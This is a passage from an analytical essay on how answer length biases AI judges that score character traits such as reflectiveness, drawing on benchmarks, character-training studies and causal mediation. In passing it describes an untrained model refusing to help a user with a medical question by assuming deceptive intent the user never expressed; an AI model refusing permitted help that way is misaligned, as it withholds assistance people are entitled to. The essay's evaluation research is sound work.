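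Whether the order effect disappears depends on the test. A judge given two identical answers can easily call a tie. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) instead swapped the order of two different pieces of creative writing. The judge contradicted itself by choosing the same position both times in 10.6 to 78.7% of pairs, depending on the model.

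### When a scorer shares the bias of what it scores

Agreement with people is a poor test of a judge if the people have the same bias. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this problem in a related field.

They studied methods that estimate how uncertain a language model is about its own answers. A good method should give wrong answers a higher uncertainty than right ones. The usual measure of this, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a lower uncertainty than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for a perfect method and 0.5 for a useless one. To calculate it, researchers need to know which answers are right, and they usually rely on an automatic scorer, which makes mistakes.

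Mistakes that have nothing to do with the uncertainty estimates do limited harm. Let *a* be the share of answers labelled right that are actually wrong, and *b* the share labelled wrong that are actually right. On average, the measured value is then:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − *a* − *b*) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

If *a* and *b* are both 0.1, a method with a true value of 0.80 gets 0.74 and one with 0.70 gets 0.66. Their leads over chance shrink by the same factor, so the better method still ranks first.

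The ranking can change when the scorer's mistakes and the uncertainty estimates both depend on length. Suppose there are 100 short answers and 100 long ones, with half of each group correct, and a useless method marks every long answer as uncertain. Its true AUROC is 0.5. If the scorer wrongly rejects 20 of the 50 correct long answers, the answers labelled right are 50 short and 30 long, and those labelled wrong are 50 short and 70 long. The method's measured AUROC is then 0.60, because it assigns high uncertainty to the long answers that the scorer wrongly rejects. More data wouldn't help, since the error doesn't average out. Santilli and colleagues prove that this happens with any bias the scorer and the method share, whether or not it involves length.

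One common way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to multiply the probabilities it assigned to each token of its answer. Every factor is below 1, so longer answers come out as more uncertain. Some popular scorers count the words an answer shares with a short reference answer and mark it down for extra ones, so they tend to reject long answers. Santilli and colleagues tested seven scorers on the answers of four models to four sets of questions. A baseline that measured only answer length did about as well as serious methods under scorers based on word overlap or similarity of meaning, but it came last under the AI judges.

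They also had people label 450 answers, and the AI judges' verdicts matched these labels best. They conclude that AI judges were the least length-biased of the scorers they tested. That was fairly easy to achieve, because the alternatives were crude and each question had a single correct answer, so the judge only had to decide whether a reply matched the reference. A judge of reflectiveness has no reference, so it can be swayed more by how thorough an answer looks.

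Character training could have the same problem. An AI judge may rank answers during training, and another may score the trained model afterwards. If both judges favour length, a training method that lengthens answers would look better than one that doesn't, even if the two instilled the trait equally well.

### Weak and negative length effects

Some studies find hardly any relation between length and score. In *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks*, Mohanty, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge to score open-ended chemistry answers from 1 to 7. The correlation between length and score, calculated separately for three models' answers, was 0.03, 0.11 and 0.15. Even at 0.15, length accounts for only about 2% of the variance in scores, compared with 39% for the SAT essays. The correlation was positive for some types of question and negative for others,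 and this pattern differed between models.

However, a correlation measures how well a straight line fits, and these data don't follow one. Answers from the model Phi-4 that scored 1 averaged about 5 words. The average rose to 72 words for a score of 6, then fell to 37 for the top score of 7. The other two models' best answers were also shorter than those one level below. Evidently, very short answers were inadequate, and the best answers made their point without extra words. A correlation of 0.11 shows neither pattern. It also can't rule out length bias, because the best answers to factual questions may be naturally short, which would partly offset a judge's preference for length.

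AI judges can penalise length when scoring translations. Zhang and colleagues took professional translations from English into ten languages, which they treated as error-free, and scored the first one or two sentences of each document. They then added the following passages one at a time, up to five in total, and rescored the text each time. Since every addition was correct, the score should have stayed the same, but it fell for all four scoring systems, two of which were Gemini 2.5 models prompted to act as judges. By the fifth passage, one of these judges deducted between 1.7 and 5.3 points out of 100, depending on the language, and the other between 1.8 and 8.5.

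These judges subtract points for each error they report, and a minor error loses 4 points on this scale. Added length can therefore lower a score here, whereas it can raise one under a checklist, because each extra sentence gives the judge another chance to report an error that isn't there. If all the false errors were minor, the first judge's deductions would amount to one false error for every three to nine passages added. Some deductions may be fair, since even professional translations contain small flaws and longer texts contain more of them, but Zhang and colleagues consider the drop too large for that explanation.

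In this experiment, the original text grew along with the translation, so the results don't show that the Gemini judges would rate the shorter of two translations of the same passage higher. The researchers tested that directly only with the two specialised scoring programs, using pairs of shorter and longer translations that two bilingual raters considered equally good. Averaged over languages, the programs rated the shorter version higher in 50 to 60% of cases.

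### The same judge on different tasks

The measurements look less contradictory when we consider what each judge had to do.

| Study | What the AI judges scored | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Pairs of spoken replies | Longer preferred by 4 to 17 points (people: 13) |
| Soumik | Pairs in which one answer is mostly a padded version of the other | From 44 points towards longer to 12 towards shorter, with a plain prompt |
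| Spiliopoulou and colleagues | Answers and summaries, on six qualities | Positive, but effectively none beyond what human scores explain |
| Santilli and colleagues | Short factual answers, checked against a reference | Smaller than for the other types of scorer |
| Mohanty and colleagues | Mostly short chemistry answers | Correlation of 0.03 to 0.15, with the best answers fairly short |
| Zhang and colleagues | Error-free translations of growing length | Loss of 1.7 to 8.5 points out of 100 |

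Gemini 2.5 Pro served as a judge in three of these studies, and the effect of length differed in each. It preferred longer spoken replies by 4 points and padded text by 40 points, but it deducted points from longer translations.

Part of the difference is probably due to how many other differences the judges could consider. The spoken replies came from different systems and varied in many ways that could matter to a listener. The padded answers said nearly the same thing as the originals, so even a slight preference for longer answers could decide the outcome. Win rates between two similar versions of a model carry the same risk.

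The effect of length also depends on the judge's instructions. A longer text gives a judge more chances to deduct points if it is looking for errors, and more chances to award them if it is looking for considerations. Reflectiveness is normally scored in the second way, so any length bias is more likely to favour long answers. A rubric with a criterion for irrelevant material might counteract this, although in *Play Favorites* longer answers scored higher even for conciseness.

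Nearly all of these results come from answers of at most a few hundred words. Chen and colleagues tested judges on texts averaging about 9,250 tokens, such as research reports and literature surveys. They measured how often the judges' verdicts matched those of experts, not whether the judges preferred long texts. Accuracy fell with length in three of the six collections of texts. In a fourth it peaked among fairly short texts, in a fifth some judges did better on longer texts, and the sixth showed no clear pattern.

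Some individual errors do look like a preference for apparent thoroughness. One user asked how to simulate an electric field around a molecule whose orientation was uncertain. The reply ran to about 12,000 tokens, most of them on general features of simulation software and only a few sentences on orientation. The AI judge, Qwen3-Max, gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. Chen and colleagues picked this case to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how common such errors are. But like the 176-word answer about the friend's novel, the reply covers many topics and barely addresses the question. A developer who wants to know whether a reflectiveness judge makes this mistake has to test that judge, with its actual prompt, on answers to the same kind of question.

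## Do judged character gains come with longer answers?

Studies of character training rarely report the length of the answers they judge, so readers usually can't tell whether answers that scored higher were also longer. None of the studies below measures how much of a gain in reflectiveness or value-grounding comes from length and how much from substance. However, they show how training could change answer length, and one large benchmark reports both scores and lengths.

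### How training could change length

Maiya and colleagues published their full training method, so we can see where length might enter it. They trained three small open models to adopt 11 personas, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and a "flourishing" one that puts the good of humanity first. For each persona, a stronger teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, is given a constitution, usually about ten first-person statements, and answers a set of questions in character. The small model, or student, answers the same questions without the constitution. Training then treats the teacher's answers as preferred and the student's as rejected.

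The training method is direct preference optimization (DPO). Let P be the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and P₀ the probability that the original model gave to it. For each question, DPO tries to increase this margin:

margin = β × [log(P(preferred) / P₀(preferred)) − log(P(rejected) / P₀(rejected))]

Here β is a constant, set to 0.1, that controls how far the model may move from the original. The formula doesn't refer to the persona, so training raises the probability of whatever distinguishes the teacher's answers from the student's, which may include length. If the teacher usually writes 300 words where the student writes 200, the student will probably learn to write more, whichever persona it is supposed to adopt.

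Long answers also affect the margin more, because the logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over its tokens. If training makes every token of a preferred answer 1% more likely, a 200-token answer adds about 2 to the bracket and a 400-token answer adds about 4. Maiya and colleagues include a per-token penalty that limits how far the model drifts, and a small term that trains the student to reproduce the teacher's answers directly, which would include where those answers stop.

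Different models wrote the preferred and rejected answers, and only one of the models had the constitution. A cleaner design would have the teacher answer each question twice, in character and out of character. Any difference in length would then come from the persona rather than from GLM's writing habits.

Singhal and colleagues' result with a reward for length alone suggests that preference training for general helpfulness can lengthen answers. But in character training the preferred answers depend on the constitution, and some constitutions call for short ones. The "nonchalant" persona's constitution describes its responses as "concise, relaxed, and effortlessly clear", so if a nonchalant model started writing more, the training would have partly failed.

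A second training stage could instead make answers longer. The student writes 10,000 descriptions of itself in response to ten requests, several of which ask for a "long" or "detailed" text. It also writes 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. Training on these transcripts, which average nearly 700 tokens, might teach the model to write at length about its values even when a user asks about something else.

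### What happened to the answers

Maiya and colleagues give one before-and-after example for each persona, all from Llama 3.1 8B. Of the eleven answers, seven got shorter, three got longer, and one was a haiku both before and after. These are approximate word counts for five of them.

| Persona | Question about | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loving | A dying grandfather | 360 | 80 |
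| Nonchalant | A neighbour's barking dog | 230 | 90 |
| Mathematical | A landmark in New York | 150 | 170 |
| Poetic | The population of the US | 20 | 75 |
| Flourishing | Avoiding an MRI scan | 10 | 170 |

Most of the answers that became shorter had been numbered lists of general advice. Before training, the model responded to the news about the grandfather with seven tips, including making a scrapbook and planning the funeral. After training, the loving model offered sympathy and asked what memories the user treasures. Most readers would probably find the second answer more loving, and a judge that favored length or formatting would have underrated the improvement.

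The flourishing example is closer to value-grounding, and its answer grew the most. The user asks how to convince a doctor that an MRI scan is unnecessary. The original model refuses to help deceive the doctor, although the user hasn't mentioned deception. The trained model asks whether the user is worried about cost, discomfort or radiation, and offers to discuss alternatives. Much of this is elaboration, but a sentence about doctors and insurance companies adds little. The long answer would mostly deserve a higher score.

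We can't estimate the average effect on length from eleven examples that the researchers selected. But the examples are evidence against the idea that the teacher's habits lengthen every answer. The effect of the second stage also varies among them. It lengthened the sarcastic answer from about 50 words to 130 and shortened the loving one from 120 to 80.

The paper's main judged comparison measures coherence, not reflectiveness. GLM 4.5 Air chose the more coherent answer from each pair of answers to 500 questions, taking the intended persona into account. The table gives the trained models' win rates against three alternatives: the original model with the constitution in its prompt, the original model with its internal activity steered towards the persona, and a model that went through only the first training stage.

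| Trained model against | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| First stage only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

Gemma's 56.5% has a standard error of 6.2 points, so it is compatible with no difference. Maiya and colleagues suggest that, when prompted, Gemma already played the personas less theatrically than the other two models, which left less to improve.

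They controlled for answer order by keeping only verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the two answers. This is sensible, but it doesn't control for length, because the longer answer is still longer after the swap. The both-orders rule that Chang and colleagues use in *EigenBench* has the same limitation. Discarding the unstable verdicts can also make a preference look stronger. Suppose the trained model wins 40 of 100 pairs in both orders and loses 20 in both, while the verdict on the other 40 changes with the order. The filter leaves 60 pairs and a win rate of 67%. If a slight preference for length decided some of those 60 verdicts, the filter would still keep them.

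The paper doesn't report answer lengths for this comparison or correct for length, in the main text or the appendices. We can't guess which way length might have biased the result. In the examples, the trained answers were usually shorter than the untrained ones, but the main comparison in this test was with the prompted model, and the paper prints no comparable set of prompted answers.

Using GLM 4.5 Air as both teacher and judge is another weakness, because any bias it has towards its own style or typical length would favour the models that learned to imitate it. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge the risk of "bias and circularity" and recommend human raters and other judges. Publishing the word counts would take less work than either and would help nearly as much with the length problem.

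### Statements of motive

Character training may also add sentences about the model itself. Maiya and colleagues noticed that after the second stage, their flourishing model tended to soften direct answers with phrases such as "As someone who cares about your health and wellbeing".

*Character Training Induces Motivation Clarification* describes the same habit in OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Its author trained the model with the flourishing constitution and a version of the first training stage, using only 350 examples. The author then tested how the trained model responded to pressure to comply with harmful requests, letting it reason in a hidden scratchpad. An AI classifier found unprompted explanations of the model's own good motives in 100% of the scratchpads. Two older Claude models came close to this rate, and the other models in the comparison had much lower rates.

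The classifier's instructions say to count a statement only if the model volunteers it and it describes the model's own motives, corrects a possible misreading (as in "not because of X, but because of Y"), and does nothing to help answer the user's question. Such statements are therefore padding for most purposes. A judge of value-grounding might still reward them because they name a value. But "I care about your wellbeing" supports a piece of advice only if the answer also explains why wellbeing favours this option over another.

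The model showed this habit even though the prompt used to generate its training answers told it not to disclose its traits or comment on them. Still, the 100% figure describes scratchpads, not answers, and comes from one model that the author calls a little overfitted. The author reports no lengths. On political questions, the trained model gave a few paragraphs that took a position, while the original tended to give bulleted lists of pros and cons, so its answers may not have grown overall.

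### Depth and brevity in real conversations

Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) provides some evidence on how reflectiveness and length go together in ordinary use. The study sampled 309,815 conversations in which users brought a subjective task to one of three Claude models. An AI labeller marked each of 339 values as present or absent in Claude's side of the conversation. The study then summarised groups of values that tend to appear together as four axes, which capture 15% of the variation.

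One axis runs from depth to brevity. Conversations that show more nuance, critical thinking, and "depth and substance" tend to show less brevity, compliance and accommodation. The newest of the three models, Claude Opus 4.7, averages 0.23 standard deviations towards depth, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averages 0.14 towards brevity.

That gap of 0.37 standard deviations would be quite visible in paired comparisons, although Anthropic describes the differences between models as small compared with those between conversations. If both models' conversations follow a normal distribution with the same spread, a random Opus conversation would be further towards depth than a random Sonnet one about 60% of the time, so a judge that always chose the one nearer the depth end would give Opus a win rate of about 60%.

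The labelling may partly explain why the axis links nuance to longer answers. "Brevity" nearly describes length, so an axis with brevity at one end will partly track length by construction. A long answer also gives the labeller more places to find nuance. The researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, but they don't mention controlling for the length of Claude's answers. Analysing long and short answers separately would show whether nuance and brevity still fall at opposite ends of the axis.

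Intellectual humility and honesty about uncertainty are parts of reflectiveness, but they belong mainly to another axis, which runs from candour to polished execution. This fits the short reply about the friend's novel, which admitted a doubt in one sentence. The length effect may be larger for weighing many considerations than for admitting that one might be wrong. If so, a single reflectiveness score would hide the difference.

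These figures also compare finished models. All three had character training along with much other training, and Anthropic doesn't yet know which part produced the differences.

### Training for one value at a time

Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, come closer to a before-and-after test. They trained eight versions of three open models towards 15 values, one at a time, including honesty, curiosity and open-mindedness. They used existing pairs of answers rather than having a teacher write new ones, and had a language model label the values in each answer. To train for honesty, for instance, they kept the pairs in which only one answer expressed honesty and marked that answer as preferred.

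This selection could unintentionally favour long answers. Suppose the labeller has a 10% chance of finding honesty in each 100 words of any answer. The labeller would find honesty in 10% of 100-word answers and 27% of 300-word answers. Among pairs with one answer of each length, the longer answer would be the only one labelled honest in 24% of cases and the shorter in 7%. Of the pairs kept for training, 77% would reward the longer answer. The 10% figure is invented, but any labeller that finds more values in longer texts would produce a similar bias.

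The results depended heavily on the method. In the assistant version of Mistral, the target value appeared in 2.8% of answers before any intervention, averaged over the 15 values. Training alone raised this to 4.5%, an instruction in the prompt to 42.9%, and both together to 48.8%. Training had a larger effect on models that weren't yet assistants. In Llama's base version, it raised the average from 1.4% to 8.8%, or to 27.4% when combined with the prompt instruction.

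Related values rose together. Models trained and prompted for honesty also expressed respect and transparency, and those trained for creativity expressed innovation. Arora and colleagues also found more empathetic and validating language whichever value they induced. The obvious explanation is that these values overlap in meaning, but longer answers would produce a similar pattern, just as essay length accounted for much of the agreement between the six TOEFL traits. The measure is the share of answers in which the labeller finds a value, with no adjustment for length.

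The labels are also uneven. Human annotators confirmed the target value in 84% of the sampled answers for honesty and 78% for open-mindedness, but only 54% for curiosity and 38% for empathy. Arora and colleagues think annotators may overlook empathy because they expect it from every assistant. A reader would need answer lengths and a stricter judge to tell whether training for open-mindedness makes a model more reflective or only makes its answers longer.

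### MoReBench before and after length correction

*MoReBench* measures something close to reflectiveness and reports response length for every model, though it isn't a study of character training. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote the criteria for its 1,000 dilemmas. A typical dilemma is whether an AI chess tutor should give fewer hints to students who have come to depend on it. The criteria cover five areas: identifying the relevant considerations, reasoning clearly, weighing the considerations, giving helpful guidance, and avoiding harmful advice.

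Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3, which is negative if it describes a fault. Another expert reviewed each set. The score is:

score = 100 × (weight of good points made + weight of faults avoided) / total weight

The judge is GPT-oss-120b, an open model the researchers picked because it was nearly as accurate as the best alternative at about an eightieth of the cost. Its verdicts matched an expert's slightly better than a second expert's did.

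Longer text has an advantage on a checklist, so the researchers also report a second score, which divides the first by the average length in thousands of characters. They test 14 models on 500 of the dilemmas and score the thinking trace (the reasoning a model writes before it answers) and the final answer separately. The table covers the five families that include models of different sizes, from the largest to the smallest in each.

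| Model | Trace score | Trace length | Trace, corrected | Answer score | Answer length | Answer, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.3 | 3,895 | 15.7 | 73.2 | 4,019 | 18.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.0 | 4,492 | 14.2 | 75.6 | 4,802 | 15.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 60.9 | 4,983 | 12.2 | 72.3 | 6,014 | 12.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50.9 | 1,272 | 40.0 | 65.5 | 2,274 | 28.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.1 | 1,898 | 30.1 | 63.4 | 2,069 | 30.6 |
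| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.1 | 2,705 | 13.3 | 74.3 | 6,098 | 12.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.4 | 2,512 | 16.5 | 75.0 | 6,398 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 36.6 | 3,373 | 10.9 | 71.7 | 5,246 | 13.7 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 50.8 | 1,272 | 39.9 | 69.9 | 6,213 | 11.3 |
| GPT-oss-20b | 57.7 | 2,338 | 24.7 | 71.7 | 5,071 | 14.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.8 | 3,164 | 22.1 | 77.6 | 5,995 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 70.3 | 3,691 | 19.0 | 75.4 | 5,973 | 12.6 |

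On thinking traces, the largest model doesn't lead in any of the five families before the correction. After it, the largest model leads in every family except Gemini. *MoReBench* suggests this is because large models can do more of the reasoning without writing it down, while small ones have to spell out steps, and the judge can only credit written steps.

That may be right, but the corrected ranking is weak evidence for it, because the model with the shortest traces comes first in all five families after the correction. Gemini is an exception to the size pattern only because its middle model has the shortest traces. The uncorrected scores follow length less closely. The longest traces score highest in the Claude, GPT-oss and Qwen families, but GPT-5-nano has the longest traces in its family and the lowest score. OpenAI and Google also tend to release summaries of their closed models' traces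 instead of the full traces, so a low Gemini score may partly reflect what the summary left out.

The size pattern mostly disappears in the final answers that users read. Before the correction, a smaller model scores highest in the GPT-5, Gemini and GPT-oss families, but the largest scores highest in Claude and Qwen. (The paper's text lists the smallest model as the leader in those two, but its table shows the largest.) After the correction, the largest leads only in GPT-5 and, by 0.3 points, in Qwen. Answer lengths vary threefold between models while scores vary by less than a quarter, so length largely determines the corrected ranking.

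The uncorrected answers are more informative for our purposes. Across all 14 models, including two from DeepSeek that the table omits, average answer length and score correlate at 0.75. This is similar to the essay results, but it depends heavily on the two Claude models, which wrote by far the shortest answers and got the lowest scores. Without them, the correlation is only 0.12. Going from 2,000 to 4,000 characters may well help a model meet more criteria, but there is hardly any sign that going beyond 4,000 does. A checklist should produce roughly this curve, although two models from one company are weak evidence for the steep part.

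*MoReBench* also includes a small test that holds length nearly constant. For 30 dilemmas, experts wrote arguments of low, medium and high quality, each around 500 words. The checklist scores differed significantly between the three levels, so they depend on something besides length.

The experts' best arguments didn't score especially well. The high-quality ones averaged 0.53, and a second set defending the opposite conclusions averaged 0.55 (53 and 55 on the table's scale). Claude Sonnet 4 scored 63.4 with answers well under 500 words. The comparison is rough because the dilemmas weren't all the same, but length can't explain this gap. Each expert had to argue for an assigned conclusion, while a model could discuss both sides. The checklist seems to reward breadth, which is easier to add to an answer than good judgement about which considerations matter.

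### Two critiques

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, the study that rewrote the overly specific criteria, also tested how much the form of the answer matters. It had models list criteria for judging each dilemma, as the human experts had done, and measured how much of the experts' content the list included. It compared this with the same model's score for ordinary answers to the same dilemmas.

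| Model | List of criteria | Ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The small models gained 25 to 33 points from the change of task, and Llama 3.1 8B's list captured more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Evidently these models can name many considerations that they leave out of an ordinary answer. Some of the gap may come from the judging, since the judge only had to decide whether a list expressed the same underlying point. But the result suggests that training a model to list more of what it can already identify would raise its checklist score substantially, making its answers longer without improving how it weighs the considerations.

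The paper argues that a good analysis organises the relevant considerations and needn't list as many as possible. This seems right as a description of moral reasoning, but it is hard to turn into criteria that a judge can mark yes or no.

Rewriting the criteria also narrowed the gap between the best and worst of 13 models from 11.7 points to 7.6. Claude Sonnet 4, whose answers were the shortest in the original benchmark, gained the most (20.8 points, against 16.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro). Perhaps a brief answer can meet a general criterion more easily than a narrow one, which would reduce the advantage of length. But Sonnet started with the lowest score and so had the most room to rise, and the paper's main analysis doesn't examine length.

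The other critique is about the correction itself. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that dividing by length encourages minimal answers that satisfy the criteria without showing the reasoning behind them. They also point out that a checklist may reward a model for mentioning a consideration even if it doesn't use it.

Kierans and colleagues present no new data, but the benchmark's results support their argument. Claude Opus 4.1 has the highest corrected score for thinking traces, 40.0. In one trace printed in *MoReBench*, about whether to charge for medical tests during a health crisis, Opus lists five considerations and then writes that it should "provide a balanced analysis", but doesn't give one. The judge rightly found no actionable steps in the trace. Qwen3-30B's much longer trace on the same dilemma proposes free tests for the poorest and a small charge for everyone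 else. Qwen's traces meet far more of the criteria on average, yet its corrected score is less than half of Opus's.

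## When is length part of the trait, and when is it a bias?

Dividing a score by answer length, as *MoReBench* does, penalizes every extra word. Whether that is fair depends on what the words add. Training can lengthen answers with elaboration or padding, but it can also raise a trait score by improving the content at the same length, for example by replacing a generic tip with a doubt about the advice.

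In the earlier hypothetical example, the model's reflectiveness score rose from 5.0 to 7.0 while its answers grew from 200 to 400 words. If length bias again accounts for 0.8 points, the 2-point gain might divide as follows.

| Source of the gain | Points | Deserved? | Would remain at 200 words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better content in the same space | 0.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Elaboration | 0.8 | Yes | No |
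| Length bias | 0.8 | No | No |

The published averages show a gain of 2.0 points and a comparison at 200 words shows 0.4, but the deserved gain is 1.2.

### Total and direct effects

The two figures that the developer can measure are what statisticians call the total effect and the direct effect. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines the total effect of a treatment as the change in the outcome when an experimenter applies it and lets everything else respond. The direct effect is the change that remains when the experimenter also holds fixed the variables through which the treatment might act. In one of his examples, a drug causes headaches, and the aspirin that patients take for them may also affect the disease. The total effect shows how well the drug works given patients' usual aspirin use, while the direct effect helps a doctor decide whether to encourage the aspirin.

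In our case training is the treatment and length plays the part of aspirin:

total effect = trained at 400 words − base at 200 words = 7.0 − 5.0 = 2.0

direct effect at 200 words = trained at 200 words − base at 200 words = 5.4 − 5.0 = 0.4

Holding length at 200 words removes the padding, but it also removes the elaboration, because the trained model no longer has room for it.

We could hold length at 400 words instead, but then the result depends on how the base model fills the extra space. If we pad its answers, they score 5.8, and the trained model's lead is 1.2 points, which is the deserved gain. If the base model uses the space to elaborate as well as the trained model does, it scores 6.6 and the lead shrinks to 0.4. Describing a comparison as "at equal length" is therefore incomplete without saying how the extra space was filled.

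The choice of length can matter even more than this. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only while on a certain drug, which works only when combined with aspirin. The drug appears useless if we hold aspirin at zero, the patient's level without the drug, but it works if we hold aspirin at a fixed dose above zero. Pearl calls the first result the natural direct effect and the second the controlled direct effect. Similarly, a model that has learned to weigh considerations could show no improvement at 50 words and a large one at 300.

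The natural version is usually hard to measure in medicine because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. It is easier to measure with language models because a developer can ask the model the same question before and after training and measure the length of each answer. But the developer must still get the trained model to write at the old length, and an instruction to be brief may change more than the length.

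Pearl's other example, sex discrimination in hiring, shows that statistics can't determine which effect is the right one to measure. The courts want to know the direct effect of an applicant's sex, and any effect that runs through qualifications isn't at issue. Length corrections instead treat the indirect path as the problem. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) count length among the "undesirable mediators", meaning variables that pass on part of a cause's effect but shouldn't. Their benchmark, AlpacaEval, has 805 instructions, and a judge compares each model's answer with a reference answer. They estimate the win rate a model would have if the two answers were equally long, and acknowledge that this assumes one wants such a comparison. For reflectiveness, part of the effect that passes through length is the trait itself.

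### When the question drives both length and score

Length can also correlate with high scores because some questions elicit answers that are both longer and better. In *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, people wrote an average of 30.9 words to explain complex events and 26.4 to explain simple ones, and raters judged the explanations of complex events to be more complex. Word count and rated complexity would rise together here even if the raters ignored length.

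This can badly distort a length correction. Suppose a hard dilemma typically gets a 400-word answer that deserves a 7, an easy one gets a 200-word answer that deserves a 5, and the judge ignores length. Across questions, answers that are 200 words longer score two points higher. A researcher who applied that rate to our trained model would subtract 2.0 points and conclude that training had achieved nothing. But question difficulty can't have caused the gain, because both models answered the same questions.

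The usual remedy is to compare answers to the same question. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) collected 16 reasoning traces per question from each of ten models on math and science problems. Hard problems may need longer reasoning and also produce more wrong answers, which would make length look harmful. The researchers therefore subtracted each question's average from the length and correctness of its traces. For most of the models, shorter traces were still more often correct.

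AI judges show the opposite pattern on medical answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rubric score 0.59 points higher and a rank 1.31 places better, comparing answers to the same question from the same judge and controlling for which model wrote them. In a second set of tests, on conversations of two to eight turns, the associated increase in score was between 0.68 and 1.23 points. Question difficulty can't explain these figures, but elaboration still can, since the longer of two answers may cover more of what the patient needs.

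### What should count as irrelevant?

Whether added words deserve credit depends on how the trait is defined. The testing profession's standard vocabulary for this problem comes largely from Samuel Messick of ETS. A construct is the quality a test is supposed to measure, and Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) describes two ways a test can fail to measure it properly. Scores can differ consistently because of something other than the construct (construct-irrelevant variance), or the test can leave out an important part of the construct (construct underrepresentation).

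Irrelevant variance can push a score in either direction. Poor readers score too low on a physics test written in difficult prose, and people who already know a famous passage score too high on a reading test that uses it. Similarly, a judge that rewards padding scores a wordy model too high on reflectiveness. But a correction that strips out elaboration creates a different problem, because the score then leaves out part of reflectiveness. Messick thinks both problems affect every test to some extent, so a developer has to decide how much of one to accept in order to reduce the other.

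He also calls the question of what is irrelevant "tricky and contentious". For example, skill in explaining mathematics may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but American mathematics teachers counted it as part of a broader construct, "mathematical power".

Length is more a part of reflectiveness than of value-grounding. Reflectiveness includes weighing considerations. If each takes about 25 words to state and assess, an answer that weighs three needs at least 50 words more than an answer that weighs one, and a fair judge should often score it higher. Value-grounding needs much less space. The short reply about the friend's novel did most of its value-grounding in 12 words: "I put honesty first here because she can still act on it." An answer may need a few more sentences when two values conflict, but a value-grounding score that keeps rising from 200 words to 400 is hard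 to justify. A length correction is therefore less likely to remove something valuable from a value-grounding score than from a reflectiveness score.

Even reflectiveness, as scorers measure it, can increase while people write less. *Reflect to interact* measured reflection in texts by medical students taking one of three versions of an online communication course. In the version with the largest change, the average reflection score rose from 11.4 in the first module to 14.2 in the third, while the average length fell from 311 words to 253. The other two versions showed smaller changes in the same directions. The students may have partly learned what the exercise called for, and longer texts may still have scored higher within a single module.

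### Should a trait score remove length?

The best reason to remove the effect of length from the scores is that longer replies take users more time to read. At about 240 words a minute, an extra 200 words take 50 seconds, and they can also obscure the main point. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that longer replies from an AI tutor were associated with lower understanding and more renewed confusion in the student's next turn. The study didn't experimentally vary length, so the students with the hardest problems may have received the longest replies. After controlling for length, replies with concrete elaboration were also associated with better understanding. These findings support cutting padding more than cutting words in general.

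Removing length, however, penalises reasoning that the reader can see. An answer that states its assumptions lets users check whether those assumptions hold for them. Kierans and colleagues similarly object that dividing by length favours minimal answers. There is also some evidence that attempts to remove the effect of length can affect other qualities. *RATE* (2024) examined a reward model designed to correct several biases in an earlier one, including a preference for length. It estimated that the length preference had shrunk less than a simple comparison suggested, and that the new model may have begun to penalise complexity. A reflectiveness judge that penalised complexity would mark down reflective answers.

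Visible reasoning isn't always good reasoning, however. Feng and colleagues also measured how much of each trace was spent checking or restating earlier steps. For most models, answers to the same question were less accurate when this share was larger. Removing abandoned lines of thought from incorrect traces raised accuracy substantially. The traces were working notes on problems with right answers, so these results may not carry over to advice about a friend's novel. But a judge shouldn't assume that an answer is better thought out because it repeatedly goes back over earlier points.

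Both sides can agree that padding deserves no credit, so the dispute is about elaboration. Elaboration takes time to read, but that doesn't make an answer less reflective, and subtracting reading time from the trait score hides both quantities. A developer might sensibly prefer an answer that scores 6.6 in 200 words to one that scores 7.0 in 400, and needs to see the score and the length separately to make that choice.

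### Desirability and information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to find out what a judge is rewarding when it prefers longer answers. They worked mainly with AlpacaEval, using a version of GPT-4 from November 2023 both as the judge and as the writer of the reference answers. They assume that the quality a judge sees in an answer has two parts:

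quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is how acceptable the answer is regardless of its length, and covers correctness, consistency and freedom from toxic language. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, estimated by conditional entropy, which doesn't rise when the answer repeats information.

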